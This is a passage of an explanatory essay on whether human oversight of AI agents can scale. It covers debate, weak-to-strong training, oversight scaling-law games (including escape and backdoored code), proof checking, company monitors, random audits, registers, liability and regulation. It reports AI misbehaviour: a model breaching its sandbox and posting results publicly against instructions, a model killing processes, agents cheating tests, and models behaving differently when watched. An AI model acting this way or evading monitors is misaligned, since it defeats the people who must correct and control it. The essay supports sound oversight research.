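2. They take turns making claims and attacking each other's.
3. A judge, who may know much less than either of them, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner, so both systems learn to make arguments that survive attack.

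Debate can save the judge a lot of checking. Suppose two models disagree about the result of a 1,000-step calculation. The judge asks whether they agree on the halfway result. If they do, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. After ten questions like this, the judge has only one step left to check. Disagreements about policy or medicine are rarely this easy to narrow to a single step.

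Using debate between AI models for oversight relies on lies being harder to defend than the truth. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found encouraging evidence for this. People answered questions about stories they couldn't read. They got 88% right after following debates between models that could read the stories, compared with 60% without any help. But two capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true.

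In recursive assistance, a person first judges work with help from AI systems. To evaluate a 500-page report, for example, the person might have AI assistants each examine ten pages and answer questions about them, then use the answers to judge the whole report. Developers train a new model on those judgements. The new model then helps people judge harder tasks, and the process repeats.

There are two main versions. In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, the new model learns to produce the answers that the person reached with assistance. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, a model learns to predict the assisted person's ratings, and developers use those predictions to train another model.

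Mistakes can build up in either version. If each of the 50 assistants has a 99% chance of handling its ten pages correctly, the chance that all of them do is only about 60%. Some faults appear only when the parts are combined. For example, a budget can contradict a staffing plan 300 pages earlier even though each is fine by itself.

A newer approach trains a strong model with a weaker supervisor. The weak supervisor labels examples, inevitably with some mistakes, and the strong model learns from the labels. The hope is that the strong model already understands the task and will pick up what the supervisor meant instead of copying its errors. Researchers measure success by how much of the gap in ability the student recovers:

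$$\text{share of gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student gets 72% right and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60%.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a modified training method, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than its supervisor but below its full ability. The researchers could measure this because they had the correct labels. If a model outperformed every person, nobody would know its full ability, and it would be hard to tell whether it had learned the task or the supervisor's mistakes.

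The three approaches also need human time at different stages. When people use debate to settle individual questions, a person has to judge each one. The other two need most of their human effort during training, which developers do once per model, so the same effort covers a thousand copies of the model or a billion.

### Scaling laws for oversight

Few studies have measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated it as a game between an overseer, the "Guard", and an AI system that tries to get past it, the "Houdini". They had many models play both parts and used the results to give each model two Elo ratings, the kind that rank chess players. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard should win with probability

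$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each side an even chance. A Guard that is 400 points behind should win one game in 11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once extra ability no longer helps. A simple counting game followed this pattern, so they then tested four games that look more like oversight. The table gives their estimates for an AI system 400 points above its overseer in general ability.

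| Game | What the overseen AI tries to do | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Win a judge over to the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid being voted out by five villagers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Get a hidden fault past a code reviewer | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so at this gap the overseers were close to useless at debate, and they failed about nine times in ten at the other games. A gap of 400 points is large, though, and means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in 11. A company that uses its best model as the monitor has no gap, but it may not trust that model and may choose an older one instead.

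The games also differed in which side gained more from being smarter. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In Mafia, villagers gained more from general ability than the hidden player did. In Backdoor Code, the side being overseen gained more. More capable models got more hidden faults past the reviewers because their faults were more likely to work, though they were no better hidden. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the overseen.

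Researchers have also studied chains of oversight, in which people trust a weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then trust that one to oversee the next. Oversight has to succeed at every link, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each link.

For example, suppose the target is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a model of equal ability. The formula then gives these results:

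| Links in the chain | Chance of success at each link | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four links are much better than one, but adding more eventually makes the chain less reliable, because each link can fail. Even the best chain in this example fails two times out of three. If the AI system has an advantage in the game over an overseer of equal ability, extra links don't help. The 400-point estimates in the first table are already based on the best number of links.

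A chain may also have to work again for each new generation of models. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of failing, and an attempt takes place every $\tau$ years, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to half is

$$t_{1/2}=\tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If a new generation of AI systems arrives every six months, with a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 3.3 years. At 1%, it takes about 34 years. This calculation treats every failure as permanent, which is too pessimistic if people can notice a failure and recover from it.

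The study is better evidence of how success changes with the gap than of how likely success is in real work. The researchers told ordinary models to act as villains, and pretending to escape is much easier than actually escaping. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a human programmer. Real monitors may also have advantages that the Guards lacked, such as access to an agent's internal activity.

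### When a computer can check the answer

In mathematics, people can already hand over almost all of the checking to software. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Doing this by hand would take far too many steps, so mathematicians write such proofs in a language like Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

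On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need almost 23 years to finish it. One independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

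Nobody had to trust Claude to accept the proof, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and an honest mistake or a deliberate trick anywhere in its millions of lines would have made the check fail. The check let mathematicians be sure that the hypothesis was true before most of them understood why. Alpöge had published no paper, only the code and a four-page note (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

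People still had to confirm that the proof was of the right statement, because a kernel can establish that a proof matches its statement but not that the statement expresses what mathematicians meant. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, about twenty lines state the theorems in Alpöge's release, so a person has to read roughly one line for every 850,000 that the software checks. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to confirm, because experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's main library. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in the library.

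Mistakes in a statement can be subtle. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. This looks right at first glance, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so it is false when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero.

A proof can also be valid without proving a paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those 290 (13%), the code did not state the main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed so.

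Humans have far less work to do in these cases, but even reading the statement can still be a big job. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Most of the work that agents do can't be proved correct the way the kernel was, because nobody can write down exactly what a correct result would be. A hospital could prove that its software never recommends more than the maximum dose of a drug, but not that the drug was right for a patient who had left something out of her medical history. Nobody could prove that a decision about benefits was fair or that an email was tactful, either.

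Software is somewhere in between. Programmers can state some properties exactly, for instance that one customer can never see another's records, and a study listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that language models are making proofs about software practical at a much larger scale. But a wrong specification does as much damage as a wrong theorem statement. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated to pass a faulty test, and a machine that checked only the test result would have approved their code.

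### Monitors at AI companies

AI companies already use layered review on their own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before people respond: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words, so it needs little enough computing power to run very often. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

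During limited internal use, an OpenAI model built for long tasks spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. It found one and posted its results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only to the company's internal chat. After this and similar incidents, including the one with the split token, OpenAI paused the model and added one part of this system, a monitor that reads whole sessions.

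When the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. Users therefore do the human part of the overseeing, and the company needs fewer dedicated reviewers. But users want the task finished, so they may be inclined to let the agent carry on.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. This is encouraging, but the test covered a small set of known problems, the model did not always misbehave the same way twice, and OpenAI graded its own results. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to kill every process it was allowed to, and the harm was small partly because the command happened to time out before it ran.

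Reading what a model writes may also become less useful. As models improve, more of their thinking can happen internally without appearing in their written reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

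Anthropic has responded by monitoring internal activity directly, partly by translating it into text. Monitors based on such tools now run in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This assessment comes from the team that builds the monitors, and it is a good reason to doubt any plan in which they soon replace most human review.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise combines monitoring with training models to behave well, sandboxing them and blocking some actions outright. These safeguards reduce how much a monitor has to catch. If blocking prevented nine in ten of the harmful decisions in the earlier example, the same monitors and reviewers would let through about 270 a day instead of 2,700.

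### Who checks the monitors?

One objection is that monitors need human overseers too. The first monitor in the example makes 144 billion judgements a day. If human time has to grow in proportion to what AI systems do, as premise 3 says, the monitor needs as many overseers as the agents did, and adding a second monitor to check the first doesn't help.

If each layer of AI monitors uses 3% as much computing power as the layer below it, even an endless series of layers adds only 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or 3.1%, to what the agents use. At that rate, computing power doesn't prevent adding more layers, but the monitors could still be wrong.

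People can test a monitor without following everything it does, by giving it sessions they already know to be harmful and counting how many it flags. If it misses about 5%, about 1,800 of these sessions are enough to measure that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The number of sessions needed is the same whether the monitor watches a thousand agents or a billion. If every copy of the monitor has the same weights and instructions, one round of testing covers them all.

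This works only for the kinds of harm in the test. A monitor could catch 95% of known problems and almost none of a kind that nobody had thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes adversarial auditing, in which auditors look for bad behaviour, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another way to find unexpected problems, in which reasoning models read real conversations and use people's responses to work out when a model has done something wrong. Millions of users then help to find failures without spending extra time, although they can't react to harm that they don't notice.

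Proof checkers are the most complete answer to the objection. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked.

Lean's developers encouraged programmers to write more independent checkers, and there are now 36, so a false proof would have to get past every one that people run. Breitner also wrote one, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it to check the Riemann proof. The checks ultimately rest on a few assumptions about set theory that mathematicians have studied for a century.

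Monitors for ordinary work have no such foundation, so they ultimately depend on people's judgements about what counts as harm. At a hospital, for example, someone has to decide whether a monitor should flag a risky dose that a doctor specifically asked for, and decide again when the treatment changes. This work grows with the variety of things agents do, and nobody knows yet whether that variety will grow nearly as fast as the number of agents.

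## Can sampling, registration and limits on agents make fewer overseers suffice?

Random audits let a small staff estimate how often agents misbehave, however many agents there are, but the audits catch few individual cases. Identifiers and registers save investigators time, and liability gives companies a reason to pay for oversight. A cap on the number of agents per overseer would guarantee each agent some human attention. The main current proposals would instead slow the growth of AI capabilities, which would give testers more time but wouldn't limit how many copies of a model companies run.

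### Random audits

If a share $p$ of all cases involves misconduct, the chance that one randomly chosen case is clean is $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ of them are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean sample, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a sample only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=-2.996$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

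$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers check 30,000 random cases and find no faults, the true fault rate is probably below one in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is three divided by the number of cases checked. The limit doesn't depend on the total number of cases, so 30,000 reviews are enough for a million cases or a billion. At five minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours, a little over a year's work for one person. If the reviewers find a single fault, the upper limit rises to about one in 6,300.

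*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations could still have a death rate of 1%.

The total number of cases doesn't affect the rate of misconduct, but it does affect the number of people harmed. If one case in 10,000 is bad, a million cases include 100 bad ones and a billion include 100,000. To be confident that a billion cases include fewer than 100 bad ones, auditors would need to review 30 million cases and find no bad ones, which is a year's work for about 1,250 people. Premise 3, that oversight needs human time in proportion to what agents do, is therefore wrong about measuring the rate of misconduct but right about keeping the number of victims below a fixed limit as agents multiply.

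Reviewers also miss faults. If they recognise a share $d$ of the faults they see, a case looks clean with probability $1-dp$, and the upper limit becomes $3/(nd)$. The last column of the table sets $d$ to 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. Trained auditors would probably do better, since the testers were busy with other work.

| Clean reviews | Hours at five minutes each | Upper limit if reviewers catch every fault | Upper limit if they catch 13.6% |
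|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 250 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 136 |
| 30,000 | 2,500 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,360 |
| 300,000 | 25,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 13,600 |
| 3 million | 250,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 136,000 |

An organisation can measure $d$ by planting known faults among the cases. But if reviewers can't recognise a certain kind of fault, $d$ is zero for that kind and more reviews won't catch it.

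Audits are a poor defence against rare disasters. If one action in 10 million causes a disaster, 30,000 random reviews have a 0.3% chance of including one, and the review comes after the harm is done. A clean sample from last month is also weak evidence that an unusual input won't make every copy of a model fail at once. Auditors can improve their chances by sampling dangerous actions more heavily. A hospital might review every dose of a high-risk drug and one in 1,000 of everything else, but it would first have to know which drugs its agents are likely to get wrong.

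Agents might also behave better when they can tell that someone is checking. Auditors should therefore choose cases after the agents have finished, from records that the agents can't edit. If auditors review a random 1% of cases, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the cases in which an agent misbehaved, if it misbehaved in 100. Invented test cases don't offer the same protection, because an agent that recognises them can behave well in the tests and misbehave elsewhere.

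Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that treating the upper limit as a best guess, in an effort to be conservative, may backfire. Suppose an old agent makes a serious mistake in one case in 1,000, while a new one has made none in 1,000 reviews. The new agent's upper limit is three in 1,000, so a cautious hospital might keep the old agent even though the new one has the slightly better record. Winkler and colleagues favour starting with an estimate based on what is already known, such as the record of similar agents, and adjusting it as reviews come in.

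### Identifiers, registers and logs

Auditors need a list of AI agents to take a random sample, and nobody has a complete one. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose several ways to track agents. These are part of what they call agent infrastructure, the technical systems outside agents that shape what agents do. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without changing how people learn to drive.

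| Tool | What it records | Who might run it | How it saves human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which copy took an action | Developers and companies that deploy agents | Investigators can go straight to the right copy |
| Register | Which person or company is responsible for an agent | A public body or trusted intermediary | Victims and regulators know whom to contact |
| Activity log | Actions, messages and intermediate results | The organisation using the agents | Auditors can sample the work and reconstruct failures |
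| Census | How many agents there are and what they can do | A public statistics office | Regulators can send their staff where agents are most common |

Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers for each copy of a model, not just the model itself, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical agents apart. Suppose 50 copies can edit a hospital's records and one of them deletes a patient's allergies. If it takes ten minutes to read each copy's log, an investigator might need more than eight hours to find the one responsible. With an identifier attached to the edit, it would take ten minutes. Identifiers could also link subagents to the agent that started them, which would help if an agent had split a harmful task into parts that each looked harmless. The login tokens that agents already use can't do this, because each works for only one service.

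A register would connect an agent to a legal person, as a licence plate connects a car to its owner. Chan and colleagues point out that this link need not be public, since an intermediary could hold it and disclose it during an investigation, as internet providers do with customers' details. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious register that ties each agent to at least one legal person and to machine-readable legal terms. Software would check the terms whenever the agent acted, and revoking them would end its authority. They list agents outside the scheme as one of its limits, and these may well be the agents that most need watching.

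People couldn't fill in a register of individual copies by hand. If 100 million agents are running at any time and each session lasts an hour, 2.4 billion sessions start every day. Software would have to issue an identifier to each copy, and people would examine the entries for deployments, each of which can cover thousands of copies.

Websites could also give agents a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If a harmful program were spreading from agent to agent, the site could close that entrance and leave the one for people open. One employee could then stop thousands of agents at once. This works only if most agents use the channel, so a site might need to attract them with faster service.

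Registers can also create false confidence. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, probably because bad sites had more to gain from a seal. Attackers can also steal agents' identifiers or use leaked records to find agents worth attacking, and people who lose their anonymity may be less willing to expose wrongdoing.

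### A census of agents

In *The Invisible Economy*, Chopra (2025) proposes a US "agentic census" that would record how many AI agents are deployed, what they can do and how they work with people. Chopra, a doctoral student at MIT, expects tens of billions of agents within a decade and notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has no framework for measuring them. He wants the census to be public because otherwise only the companies that build agents would have this information, and they could foresee economic disruption before local officials did.

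The proposal is mainly about jobs. In a demonstration covering all 50 states, Chopra's project found that AI could put pressure on $12.8 billion of economic activity and 116,000 workers in North Carolina. These figures estimate what agents could do and don't count the agents at work. Even an accurate count would not show whether the agents were behaving well. For oversight, the most useful addition would be the hours agents run, because regulators could then calculate the human attention available per agent-hour in each industry.

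Companies would have to report continuously how many agents they run, with auditors checking a sample of the reports. If the number of agents grew 4.6-fold a year, as the capacity to run them recently has, a count would be out of date by 10% after about three weeks, so a census every ten years would be useless.

### Making companies pay for oversight

Liability can increase oversight without requiring the government to know how many overseers are enough. If a company has to pay for the harm its agents cause, it has a reason to hire reviewers, improve its monitors or run fewer agents, whichever is cheapest.

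Suppose a hospital could pay another reviewer $100,000 a year to prevent five mistakes, each of which would cost a patient $50,000. The reviewer is worth hiring because the harm prevented is worth $250,000. If the hospital had to compensate every victim, it would save $150,000 after paying the reviewer. But if only one patient in five can prove what happened and win compensation, the reviewer saves the hospital only $50,000 in claims, which is less than the salary, so it won't hire one. Logs and registers make liability more effective because they help more victims prove their case.

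Courts can already hold companies responsible in some cases. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian decision against Air Canada, which had argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Responsibility is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. *AI Identity* (2026) says that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act classifies risks but does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate.

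Under a fault-based rule, a company pays for harm its agent causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, so courts have to decide how much oversight was reasonable. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful, so courts don't have to judge its oversight, but someone still has to show which company's agent caused the harm. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could deter companies from using agents at all if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

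Insurance could spread the cost and also improve oversight, because an insurer can charge careless companies more. Chan and colleagues suggest that records of how often overseers reject an agent's actions could help insurers set prices. But insurance works best when losses are independent. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere, there might be no claims for decades and then 1,000 in a single day.

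Neither liability nor insurance works well for harms larger than a company can pay for. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent $100 billion of damage than $1 billion. Liability and insurance also mostly take effect after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

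- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two such people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act sets no ratio of overseers to systems and no minimum time for a review.

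None of these duties is in force yet for high-risk systems. EU lawmakers have delayed them until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as *Regulating AI Agents* notes. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Epoch AI's estimate of 33 to 171 million frontier agents is for the end of 2027, so companies could be running many agents before the duties apply.

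Many of those agents will fall outside Article 14 anyway, because it covers only safety components of certain products and uses in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* also finds the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. A company could give an overseer a stop button for 1,000 agents, but it is useful only if that person learns in time which agent to stop.

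Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has a more basic objection to such duties. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can cite the person overseeing a system as a reason to trust it, and blame that person when the system fails.

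Anthropic's finding that testers approved most of the dangerous commands supports the first part of Green's argument. But people reject plans far more often than individual commands, so the finding doesn't show that human oversight always fails. A duty to have a person in charge can be useful if that person has time, skill and authority. Article 14 requires overseers to have the right abilities, but an organisation could meet it on paper without testing whether its overseers catch mistakes.

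Green would instead shift the burden of proof to the institution that wants to use the algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using it at all and give evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the justification before the agency could proceed.

This approach suits a shortage of overseers better, because the work grows with the number of deployments instead of the number of decisions. An agency could satisfy part of it by publishing how many planted faults its reviewers caught. But it would be slow, and an agent's model might change several times before a public review ended. Officials would need to decide which changes required a new review. Otherwise, agencies could win approval for one system and end up running a very different one.

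### A cap on agents per overseer

A cap on the number of agents per reviewer would limit the ratio directly. The hypothetical firm with 10 reviewers and 1,000 agents running day and night has an average of 2.4 reviewers on duty. If the law allowed at most 50 agents for each reviewer on duty, the firm would have to employ 84 full-time reviewers or cut its agents to about 120.

The cost of human reviewers might be acceptable for expensive agents. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, sharing one among 50 agents adds $1 to the cost of each agent-hour. At current prices, an hour of a frontier agent's work might cost $9 to $90, so oversight would add between 1% and 11%. With ten agents per reviewer, oversight would add 6% to 56%. For agents running a cheap model, oversight would be a much larger share of the cost. Epoch AI's low estimate implies that the United States might have 24 million frontier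 agents. If each reviewer oversaw 50 of them, the country would need about 2 million full-time reviewers.

A firm could get around a cap on the number of agents by running fewer, faster ones. A limit on actions per reviewer-hour would be harder to evade, but someone would have to define an action and decide whether deleting a patient's records counts the same as renaming a file. Neither limit would guarantee that the reviewers were attentive.

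A cap on agents per overseer would also make birth rates matter much more. Without one, growth in the number of agents affects the ratio far more than any change in population. If the cap and the share of people working as overseers stayed fixed, a country whose population halved could run only half as many agents. Countries with shrinking workforces, such as South Korea, have the most reason to want agents and would face the most pressure to loosen the cap.

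### Slowing the development of AI

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed limits on what AI models can do and how fast they improve, not on how many copies run. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation with five elements:

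1. risk assessments;
2. testing and auditing;
3. outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, with access like an employee's;
4. a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models faster and faster;
5. pacing the frontier, the general rate at which the most capable models improve.

The speed limit would make companies wait before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026), a technology writer. A wait can partly substitute for staff, because the same people have longer to test each model. Ten testers with 60 days have about as many working hours as 43 testers with 14 days. But the extra time helps only with checks that people do once per model. It doesn't reduce the work of finding individual mistakes once millions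 of copies are running.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Amodei calls this a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that pauses training can use the idle chips to run more agents, so slower development could temporarily raise the number of agents per overseer.

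OpenAI's proposal ties the limits more closely to people. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Human oversight would then be a condition for developing more capable AI.

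Constantin points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI would measure capabilities by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This is a drawback for oversight because two models with the same score could differ greatly in how easy they are to monitor.

Both companies would benefit from some forms of slowdown, which is a reason not to let them set the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for slower progress, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. The proposals could still be right, and Amodei does ask for binding law. He also says federal rules should generally be a minimum that states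 can exceed, and that complying with them should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks even Anthropic's own safety practices are badly inadequate.

### Bills in the US Congress

Three bills before Congress would give the government some of these powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. The bills would not override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

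| Bill | Main sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |

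Placing evaluators inside AI companies could be a very efficient use of scarce specialists, because an evaluator who finds a fault before release can prevent it in every copy of the model. Employee-like access would also let evaluators see problems that a company leaves out of its reports. They would need enough independence to report bad news, and their checks would cover the models but not the work agents do for a hospital or a bank.

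Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act combines such evaluators with possible limits on growth, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If the capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would be about ten times larger by then. The White House has moved faster on one part of the problem, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Would rivals take advantage?

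The main objection to any of these limits is that other companies or countries would ignore them. OpenAI says that its September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants common rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. A national law can solve this problem among American companies, but not between the United States and China.

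Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead. The United States could absorb one such delay, but not one for every new model unless it also slowed China or reached an agreement with it. Amodei wants to do both, through chip export controls and safety talks. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

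Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, instead of waiting for an international agreement. Starting at home would also show whether the rules work, although a rival might see the slowdown as a chance to catch up.

A company can avoid a cap on agents per overseer by moving its agents abroad while keeping its customers at home. A law could counter this by covering agents wherever they run, as long as people in the country use the results. The EU's AI Act already applies in this way to AI systems outside Europe. Such a law would protect a careful bank from a competitor that rents unsupervised agents overseas, but it couldn't stop a foreign army from letting one officer control more drones.

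## Can citizens keep control of government when AI agents do most of its work?

Citizens could keep control of a government that runs on AI agents, but they would have to rely more on law and elections and less on the government's need for them. Agents don't vote, so adding more of them doesn't dilute citizens' votes. But governments have also needed people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have had to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Agents could remove much of that need, far more than falling birth rates would.

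### Formal power and leverage

Formal power is what the law gives citizens, such as the right to vote, stand for office or take the government to court. Leverage is the power people have because the government would lose something if they stopped cooperating. Someone can have one without the other. For example, a foreign engineer who runs a city's power grid has leverage but can't vote, and retired citizens keep their vote after they can no longer go on strike.

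If a government needs 100,000 officials and half of them strike, half its work stops. If agents do 90% of the work and only 10,000 officials remain, a strike by half of those officials stops 5% of the work. Every official still has a vote, but the government has much less reason to settle.

| Role | What people can withhold | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and taxpayers | Labour and tax revenue | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages |
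| Officials | Cooperation with an unlawful or harmful policy | Agents decide cases and draft rules |
| Soldiers and police | Obedience | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance |
| Protesters | Public order | Governments predict and prevent unrest |

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. Their argument has six steps:

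1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because none of them can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
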